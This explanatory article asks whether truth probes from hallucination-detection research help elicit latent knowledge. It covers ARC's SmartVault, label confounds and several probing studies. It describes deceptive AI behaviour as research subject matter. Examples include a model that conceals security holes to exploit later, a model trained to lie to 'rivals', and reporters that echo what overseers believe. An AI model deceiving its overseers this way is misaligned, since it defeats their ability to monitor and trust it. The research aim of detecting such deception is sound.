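# Does hallucination detection help to elicit what AI models know?

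## Detecting hallucinations and eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, even when the people overseeing it cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems aligned with human interests, posed the problem under that name in December 2021. Hallucination detection is the more everyday task of flagging false or unsupported statements produced by language models, the programs behind chatbots. These statements can be as fluent and confident as the rest of a model's output.

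Since 2022, researchers in both fields have trained truth probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The researchers hope that these numbers separate true statements from false ones even where the model's output does not. Hallucination researchers have trained many of these probes. Whether their work helps with ELK depends in large part on how probes work and where their training data comes from.

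### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector using the ones that come before it in the text. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called an activation, or in many papers a hidden state. Aiersilan (2026) examined three models in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 activations.

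To a person the numbers mean nothing. But if the model's computation differs between true and false sentences, the difference has to show up somewhere in them, and a simple classifier can look for it. The usual choice is a linear probe:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of $h$ by the matching weight, adds up the results and adds $b$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes about 0.12. To train the probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, save the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. In the basic version the language model itself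 stays exactly as it was. (Hallucination papers often flip the labels, so that a high $p$ means "probably false".)

The probe's weights also define a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given activation lies. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction. Aiersilan's datasets have only 400 items each. With 4,096 weights and so few examples, some direction will separate almost any labelling, including a random one, so only a probe's score on examples outside its training set is very informative.

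That score is usually an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Suppose a hallucination detector scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

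AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen for flagging an answer, so it is useful for comparing methods. But it is easy to read too much into, because it also doesn't depend on how common errors are. For example, if a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 15% of true ones, then on 1,000 answers of which 50 are false, it will catch 40 false answers and wrongly flag about 140 true ones.

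### The SmartVault

ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates its problem with a hypothetical example. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

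Footage can look good either because the diamond is safe or because a thief has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. Some action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, so the judges can rely only on the footage and rate both outcomes equally well. A strong enough search may find actions that lead to either outcome.

Unlike the judges, the predictor has to represent the doctoring somewhere in its computation to forecast correctly what a doctored camera will show. In that fairly thin sense it "knows" about the tampering, and the owner would like access to that information. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter, which is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

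The obvious way to train the reporter, which ARC takes as its baseline, is to use easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is crude and humans can see what happened. Humans answer questions about these scenes, and the reporter is trained to match their answers. The hope is that its answers stay honest in scenes nobody can follow. ARC finds this easy-to-hard generalization plausible on its face, because the predictor already represents what is going on and the most natural way to answer may be to put that into words.

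They object that at least two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for instance, the translator checks which point holds the diamond and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A human simulator ignores most of that and answers with what a human would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted footage. In the easy scenes the human is right, so both reporters give the same answers and training penalises both equally. But when a capable AI fakes the footage well enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it's fine.

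Errors in the labels make the problem worse. If humans mislabel some training scenes, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and fits the data better than the honest reporter does. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that even training on a flawless list of answers gives an AI no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling questioners what they believe is true.

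Better labels help only to a limited extent. ARC considers two ways to label more scenes correctly: having a human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the scene from inside knowledge, or giving the labellers AI assistants that teach them new science. In each case, though, ARC can describe a reporter that simulates a better-informed human, passes the new training, and still fails on tampering that exploits something even that human doesn't understand.

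Christiano and colleagues look for training strategies that work in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they find one plausible counterexample. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they don't predict that it would be a human simulator. That leaves the question open to experiments, such as those with truth probes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They also clarify that "latent" means hidden from the person asking, so the model may observe the fact directly. In one of their examples, a drone streams camera and laser-ranging data to a human, who receives all the data but cannot interpret the laser readings. The theorem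 does not strictly cover probes, because they work on activations, but access to activations does not necessarily avoid the problem. ARC's reporter also has access to the predictor's internals, and the ambiguity between translator and simulator still arises.

Recent work often assumes the model is hostile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, 2026) describes ELK as extracting information from a model that is misaligned and knows more than its overseer, the person or weaker model that judges its outputs. Its example is a model that scans code for security holes and leaves some unreported so it can exploit them later. The SmartVault's predictor isn't hostile, but nobody has yet trained it to answer questions honestly. Both cases involve a knowledge gap, meaning that the model knows the answer and the overseer does not.

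### Hallucination detection as a task

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for the concept, and it counts every kind of error as a hallucination. Here, the term means a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. By that definition, a model can hallucinate without knowing the right answer. If it never learned an obscure poet's birth year and guesses, the guess is a hallucination, but the model has no latent knowledge of the year to elicit. ARC's standard for a failure is much narrower because it requires the model to understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong.

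In the work relevant here, a hallucination detector receives a question, the model's answer and the model's activations, and outputs a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. To build training data, Orgad and colleagues start from questions with reference answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and "Hartford". They let the model answer freely, compare its answer with the reference and record a correctness label of 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The comparison can be as crude as checking for a matching string of text, which Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) do for trivia questions in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. Others use a second language model to make the comparison.

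Long answers need labels for individual details, since one paragraph can mix real and invented ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to pick out the names, dates and citations in each answer and look for evidence for them. A human annotator who repeated this for 50 items agreed with the model on 84%. In a separate test with planted errors, the model caught about 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the correct details. The researchers counted an item as hallucinated when the search turned up too little information to decide, so a correct detail that the web could not confirm would go into the training data as an error.

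The probe's performance also depends on which token's activation it uses. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, probing there instead of at the last token of the response raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

A probe for detecting hallucinations takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations it reads. Semantic entropy takes much more, because it samples several answers to the same question and measures how far they disagree in meaning. Fact-checking pipelines that search the web are slower still. Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for a linear probe on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the model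 raised the probe's score to 0.90. Because a probe needs so little computation, it can highlight doubtful names while the text is still appearing, or make the system decline to answer when the risk of hallucination is high.

Hallucination detection scores vary widely with the test set-up. Aiersilan got AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 on answers supplied by the benchmark, which paired each true answer with a false one. Under the same protocol, methods based on repeated sampling did no better than chance. Aiersilan attributes this to the protocol, since the sampled text has no connection to the supplied answer. Mrykhin and Malykh probed answers that models wrote themselves, and their plain linear probes scored between 0.51 and 0.82. When they trained a probe on two datasets and tested it on a third, it scored only 0.51 to 0.57. The two papers used different models and questions, so the comparison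 is loose, but a high score on familiar questions doesn't guarantee a similar score on unfamiliar ones.

### How truth probes reached hallucination research

Truth probes came out of AI safety. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), by Burns, Ye and colleagues, presented a probe that needs no labels because it relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The paper's conference entry lists "AI alignment" and "honesty" among its keywords. Burns and colleagues explicitly connected their work to ELK. ARC had framed a worst-case theoretical problem, and they wanted to make progress on an empirical one with the models of the day. They were concerned that people who rate a model's answers may reward errors they cannot detect. They noted that they had not tested the probe on a model that was actively lying, because they lacked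 a suitable test.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from the problem of hallucination. They expected a model's activations to indicate whether a statement is true because this information helps the model predict the next words. After writing that the sun orbits the Earth, for example, a model is likely to call this an old misconception, whereas after a true sentence it is more likely to move on to other planets. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly from reference tables, and trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics to classify sentences on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. They proposed running it alongside a chatbot to mark or delete false statements. They judged the label-free probe unsuitable for this, partly because it needs two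 versions of each prompt and training data from the topic it will be used on.

The third early paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), belongs partly to both camps. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each attention head (a component within a layer) of the model LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best head's probe classified 83.3% of answers correctly. They reported a 40% gap between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's own answers, which they described as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". Shifting activations in directions associated with truthful answers while the model wrote raised the truthfulness of a related model, Alpaca, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues wrote that they followed Burns and colleagues in eliciting latent knowledge from activations, but they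 also aimed to reduce ordinary hallucinations.

*Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of disagreements between probes and model outputs, concludes that a probe's higher accuracy is probably not a sign that the model has hidden knowledge. The probe has an advantage because it is trained on labelled examples that the model has not seen. After training on true examples from the same dataset, the model gave more accurate answers than the probe.

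Hallucination researchers quickly adopted the method. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), Duan, Yang and Tam compared the hidden states of LLaMA models on genuine and fabricated answers and found that they differed. Papers on both hallucination and alignment now cite the early work. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) cites all three early papers as its direct motivation for detecting hallucinations from internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), an alignment paper, cites two of them, the label-free probe and the work of Azaria and Mitchell, as evidence that the gap between what models know and what they output exists in practice as well as in theory.

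### Two positions

One position holds that the shared method gives ELK usable tools and some practice in testing them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, come closest to stating it. They found that probes trained on simple factual statements carried over to logically compound sentences and to question answering, and they suggest that probes may be a promising approach to ELK. The probes also generalized better in a more capable model. Those trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones in Llama-2-7B, but did better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5) on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The argument for the position has to be pieced together from several papers. If a model represents truth in one consistent way, that representation should not depend on whether a human can check the statement, so a probe that finds it on trivia questions would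 also find it on questions the overseer can't check. Testing on unseen topics and comparing against simpler methods, as hallucination researchers do, would help to show whether it had.

The opposing position is that researchers tuned the shared method for a different problem. Few authors argue this explicitly either, and it is largely an inference from comparing ARC's argument with how hallucination datasets are labeled. Labeling an answer as correct requires a person who knows the right answer or a reference work that contains it. Detectors are therefore trained and tested on questions the overseer can judge, where a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers. Bao and colleagues themselves say the main difficulty for ELK is finding patterns that still hold on questions human evaluators cannot verify. Orgad and colleagues found that probes did not generalize even between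 checkable tasks that require different skills, and took this to mean that models encode several distinct notions of truth. If so, one of them could be "what a well-informed grader would accept", and a detector that relied on it could top every hallucination benchmark and still repeat the grader's mistakes.

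## What a correctness label can teach a probe

Training pushes a probe towards whatever pattern in the activations best predicts its correctness labels. That pattern could reflect at least four things: whether the statement is true, whether the overseer believes it, whether the model believes it (in the thin sense that its computation treats the statement as true), and whether the model asserts it. All four hold for "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". But suppose a model reviews a program, finds a security hole that its overseer would miss, and reports that the program is safe. The report is false and the model believes it is false, but the model asserts it and the overseer believes it, so the overseer will label it correct.

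A probe that detects hallucinations should track the truth, since a false answer misleads the user whether or not the model believes it. A probe used as an ELK reporter should instead track the model's belief, as a direct translator does. When the model knows the answer, its belief is true, so one probe could serve both purposes.

### Who knows the answer

Whether anyone can train and check such a probe depends on what the overseer knows as well as on what the model knows.

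| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer can check** | Correct answers to ordinary questions, and lies the overseer can catch | Hallucination from ignorance, such as a guess at an obscure poet's birth year |
| **The overseer cannot check** | The knowledge gap, which is the case ELK is about | A guess that nobody can mark |

Hallucination from ignorance and the knowledge gap are in opposite corners of this table. The overseer can look up the poet's birth year, but cannot find out that the SmartVault's camera was doctored.

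Reliable correctness labels exist only for the top row. There, most right answers come from questions the model knows the answer to and many wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so a probe could also score well by detecting the model's uncertainty. Such a probe would help little with the knowledge gap, where the model may not be uncertain.

### The argument from the labels

The main argument against relying on hallucination probes for ELK extends the point that Christiano and colleagues made about reporters. It has three premises:

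1. Labels record what an overseer can check, using the overseer's own knowledge, a reference answer or a second model.
2. On questions the overseer gets right, "this is true" and "the overseer would accept this" give every item the same label.
3. Training rewards a probe only for matching the labels, so a probe that reads truth and a probe that reads the overseer's belief do equally well.

If all three hold, the labels give no reason to expect one of these probes over the other, because their answers differ only on questions the overseer gets wrong.

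The premise about where labels come from fits common practice. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, reviewed the rules that several well-known detection papers use to label short answers. Most count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, passes a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. Another uses GPT-4 to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. None of these rules explicitly requires evidence beyond the reference.

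Marks and Tegmark (2023), who train probes, also support the premise that the readings agree. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they used simple, uncontroversial statements about topics such as cities and the sizes of numbers. They acknowledge that such statements can't separate truth from closely related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

Hallucination data separates truth from what the model asserts. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, so a probe that classified everything the model asserts as true would misclassify all of those answers. Separating truth from what the model believes is harder, because models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones.

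*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined the exceptions, which are wrong answers that a model confidently endorses and right answers that it confidently rejects. Lu sampled eight answers per question from each of four models, on mathematics problems and on questions about film actors. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether it believed them. Using only correctness labels, Lu then took the direction from the average activation of wrong answers to that of right answers in one subject, and tested it on the exceptions in the other. In all eight tests, the direction had between a 57% and 87% chance of ranking a random endorsed wrong answer above a random rejected right one. A direction that tracked truth would usually rank the right answer higher.

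This is a fault in a hallucination detector, but it might be closer to what we want for ELK. Still, it isn't clear that the direction tracks belief, because, as Lu notes, a model's later "yes" may reflect commitment to an answer as well as a judgement that it is correct. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. Lu also selected confident judgements, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

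### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An overseer labels 800 easy statements and gets every one right. Two probes trained on these labels match all 800. One detects whether a statement is true, and the other is a human simulator that predicts what the overseer would say. The overseer then labels 200 harder statements and gets 60 of them wrong without noticing.

| | Probe that reads truth | Human simulator |
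|---|---|---|
| Matches the labels on the 800 training statements | 100% | 100% |
| Matches the overseer's labels on the 200 new statements | 70% | 100% |
| Matches the truth on the 200 new statements | 100% | 70% |

The human simulator would score 30 points higher on the overseer's labels. Scoring the probes against the truth would reverse the ranking, but the overseer doesn't have the right answers to the 60 statements. The problem would also be easy to miss if the test set included another 800 easy statements. The probe that tracks the truth would then score 94% and the human simulator 100%, which would look like a slight difference in accuracy.

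The leaderboard fails because the overseer's mistakes correlate with one probe's answers. If the 60 mistakes had been random, neither probe could have predicted them, and both would have matched 70% of the labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved a general version of this for AUROC. Label errors that are independent of a detector's scores add noise and can pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't systematically favour any method. Errors that correlate with the scores do favour some methods, and a bigger test set wouldn't remove that bias.

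Real hallucination leaderboards have had this problem, partly because of answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared six detection methods on answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to real search queries. When the answers were labelled by word overlap, the best method was eRank, which measures how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively occupy, with an AUROC of 0.825. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, eRank fell to 0.632 and semantic entropy led with 0.742. Santilli and colleagues found that a common version of the overlap score favours short answers. Some detection methods give long answers higher uncertainty scores, so they score better on these labels because they share the same bias.

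In both studies, human annotators judged a sample of the answers, and the model judges matched their judgments more closely than word overlap did. If the overseer cannot judge the answers to a question, there may be no better labels to compare with.

### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small game in which two readings of a probe agree on some trials and are opposites on others. Each prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and each prompt assigns the letters to 0 and 1 afresh, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

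Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma-2-9B the game. With an ally, the model earned 1 point for a true answer and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation.

Jayabahu then fitted a linear probe on ally trials only, to predict the secret bit from the activation just before the model's reply. On those trials the secret bit is also the answer that the game prescribes, so training a probe to predict the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer will rank trials where the bit is 0 above trials where it is 1.

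This leads to an exact relation between the two AUROCs. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on a random rival trial where the bit is 0. Ignoring ties, which count as one half,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The two scores always sum to one because the second set of labels is the first set flipped. A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

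At the model's final layer, the ally-only probe had an average truth score of 0.006 over three separately trained copies of the model. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, it scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. A linear probe could therefore still recover the bit, so the low ally-only score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Four other trained models that lied on nearly every rival trial gave similar results, with scores of at most 0.056 for the ally-only probe and 1.000 for the probe fitted on both kinds of trial.

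The ally-only labels did not determine which reading the probe learned. In several models, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials perfectly at earlier layers and reversed the ranking only at later ones. Two training runs from the same Llama-3.1-8B base gave final-layer scores of 0.056 and 0.815. The model with the higher score had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit.

The clearest case did not involve reinforcement learning. Jayabahu used differently worded prompts to instruct Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, and compared two probes on one of these prompts. One probe was trained only on ally trials with that prompt, and the other only on ally trials with a reference prompt. Both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, so accuracy on honest examples did not distinguish them, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

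Jayabahu's most important caveat is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe might be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 in this version and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models deceived reliably in it. Mixed fitting also used about twice as many examples (700 against roughly 350). Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal amounts of data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Recovering the bit with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it.

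A further limit for ELK is that the game contains no knowledge gap, because Jayabahu knew the bit on every trial. The game separates truth only from the prescribed answer. Mixed fitting works by adding labelled examples on which these two readings disagree. To separate truth from the overseer's belief in the same way, someone would need correct labels for questions that the overseer gets wrong.

### How far the argument goes

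One reply is that a linear probe is too simple to simulate a human by itself. ARC's reporter could be a large network that works out what a person would conclude from the footage. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can track the overseer's belief only if the model already computes that belief, or something close to it, and represents it along some direction. That should leave far fewer wrong solutions for training to find.

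There is some evidence that a probe trained on correctness labels can learn to predict the correct answer rather than the model's output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They pointed out that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's output, since the two match on those prompts. In the middle layers, it usually predicted the correct answer. On Bob's prompts, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

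But the wrong solutions weren't rare. Mallen and colleagues also tried probes with random weights, flipping the sign where necessary to fit the training data. Directions that follow the correct answer in both contexts were fairly common, and so were directions that change with the context. Jayabahu's reversed probes were linear too. A model that learns from human writing plausibly represents what people believe, because people's beliefs help to predict what they write.

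Another reply is that labels can come from something better than human opinion. An overseer can wait for an outcome, take a measurement, or stage an event and record what happened. ARC objected that even with better labels for the SmartVault, a model may still know things that no labeller does. Christiano and colleagues add that closing this gap could be impractical, because teaching people everything a model has learned could take far more computation than training the model did, even with AI assistants to speed up science.

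Within that limit, carefully chosen training data can rule out many wrong readings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on data that reverses the usual link between truth and some other feature. In one test, the prompt includes examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes a wrong answer the more likely continuation. Another test gives the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. A third asks for a sum in square brackets, then offers the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three.

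This is good evidence that labels can teach a probe to ignore likelihood, a character's beliefs and obedience to instructions. Researchers can write examples where each of these conflicts with the truth because they know the answers to questions such as 7 × 6. They can do the same with popular misconceptions, as TruthfulQA does, but a probe that predicts what an expert would say also passes that test. Nobody can deliberately build a training set around mistakes that no expert has noticed.

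One can also accept the whole argument about labels and still expect probes to work, because equal training loss doesn't show whether a probe will learn to track the truth or human belief. In the middle layers of both Mallen and colleagues' models and Jayabahu's, training on ambiguous labels produced probes that tracked the truth. These results are counterexamples to the claim that probes trained on correctness labels must follow human belief.

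It is weaker when the labels contain systematic mistakes, because the two readings no longer fit equally well. If the invented overseer had also mislabelled 16 of the 800 training statements, the probe that reads truth would match 98% of the labels, while the human simulator would still match 100%. Valjakka and colleagues found much larger errors when they compared automated labels with human labels for 900 answers. With a prompt that focused on whether the reference answer supported the model's answer, GPT-5.4 marked 110 of Llama-3-8B's 166 correct answers as hallucinations, often apparently because they added true details that the short reference didn't mention. It wrongly flagged only 20 with a prompt that focused on contradictions and false claims. The choice of judge also mattered, as Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 27 with the first prompt. In another test, removing the extra details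 reduced the share of correct answers that were wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. A probe trained on labels like these could fit them better by detecting extra detail than by detecting falsehood.

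## What hallucination detectors read: truth, recall or doubt

When a model gets an ordinary question wrong, it often has little stored about the subject and is often unsure what to answer. Both tend to be less common when it answers correctly, so a detector could pick up either one instead of falsehood.

These invented examples show how the signals can come apart:

| The model's answer | Is it false? | Does the model recall something relevant? | Is the model unsure? |
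|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong guess at an obscure poet's birth year | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lucky guess at the same birth year | No | No | Yes |
| "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", from a strong association between the two names | Yes | Yes | No |
| "This program is safe", after the model has found a security hole | Yes | Yes | No |

A detector of doubt or missing recall would flag both guesses about the poet and miss both confident falsehoods. Of these four statements, only the report about the program clearly involves latent knowledge, because the model's own computation treats it as false. The model may treat the claim about Obama as true.

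Doubt counts as latent knowledge only in a limited sense. An honest reporter should convey that the model is unsure, but this doesn't provide the right answer. Recall shows that the model has stored something, but not whether it is correct.

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know whether a model recalls something. For example, a developer who has tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model is withholding it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) borrows a method from human deception research that looks for signs of recognition instead of a confession. It found a recognition signal in models that concealed what they knew. After unlearning, which is training meant to erase knowledge, the signal fell to the level for items the models didn't know.

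### Hallucinations that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect recall, not truth. In their main example, a model has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" in its training text. It can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but also to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". They call the wrong answer an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, they call that an unassociated hallucination.

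Cheang and colleagues sorted real errors by testing how models' answers depended on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They gave each model 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata facts and recorded its answers. They then reran the prompts while blocking attention from the subject's tokens (such as "Barack Obama"), so that the rest of the computation could not use what the model had stored about the subject. If the answer depended on that information, the model's next-token probabilities should change a lot.

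They measured this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. They counted an error as associated if its change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

Cheang and colleagues then trained and tested detectors on each type of error separately, always against correct answers. The AUROCs for Llama were:

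| Detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The page views contain no information from the model, yet they detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did. A high AUROC on a typical set of factual questions may therefore largely reflect how obscure the subjects are.

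Training the model to decline doubtful questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama, each to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one type of hallucination and answer 1,000 that the original model had got right. The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new questions of that type, but the version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new questions of its type. The first version also refused 28% of the questions behind associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished associated hallucinations from correct answers.

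Their explanation is that a strong memory of the subject pushes the last token's activation in a direction specific to that subject, so correct answers and associated hallucinations both scatter. Unassociated hallucinations stay closer together because little besides the shared wording of the prompts affects them, so they have a common pattern that can be learned in training.

Associated hallucinations are also more common for subjects people are likely to ask about. Among the least viewed subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. Among the most viewed, 14% were associated and 34% unassociated, so associated hallucinations made up almost three in ten errors. Detectors will therefore look better on a benchmark of mostly obscure people than they would on famous people.

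The sorting test creates some of the similarity between correct answers and associated hallucinations, because it counts an error as associated only if the error depends on the subject more strongly than the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results. They also corrupted the activations of the subject and of the last token, and found that both mattered for correct answers and associated hallucinations alike. Still, the best probe's score of 0.69 is well above chance, so internal states hold some information about truth.

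What this means for ELK is less clear, because the sorting test doesn't show whether the model also has "Honolulu" stored. If the model doesn't, and takes Chicago to be Obama's birthplace, a perfect direct translator would report that the false statement is true. The low AUROC would then reflect a failure to detect hallucinations, but not a failure to read the model's beliefs. If "Honolulu" is stored, the probe is missing the kind of knowledge that ELK is meant to recover.

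### How much of the signal is doubt?

Strong recall also tends to make a model confident. In Cheang and colleagues' data, the model concentrated its probability on a few answers for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and spread it more widely for unassociated hallucinations. A probe might therefore be measuring doubt, which can often be measured from the model's output probabilities without access to its activations.

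Orgad and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions by probing the tokens of the answer itself, which they prompted a language model to find in each response. But a probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. There was no answer yet to be true or false, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that this early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

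A simple measure of doubt, the lowest score the model gave any of its answer tokens, reached 0.75. Reading activations at the answer therefore added about 0.10. For Llama-3-8b-instruct the gain was smaller, from 0.79 to 0.83.

Most of this gain disappeared when the task changed. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes usually beat chance, but they rarely beat the simple measure of doubt on the new dataset. They transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. This fits the researchers' view that models encode several notions of truth. However, the part that transfers widely may be mostly doubt, since any difficult task can produce doubt.

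They also tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict the kind of error it tends to make. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise particular patterns in the answers. Across four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These scores measure how well a probe distinguishes one pattern from all the others, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary detection scores. Still, they suggest that it is much easier to detect from activations that a model's answers will vary widely than that it will keep repeating the same mistake.

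*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested more directly what a model learns when trained to predict its own errors. The researchers trained ten open-weight models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. Training adjusted a small set of added weights as well as a linear probe, so the model itself changed, unlike in basic probing. The models' verbal estimates before training had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), while the probe's estimates after training had a correlation of 0.73 on topics outside the training set.

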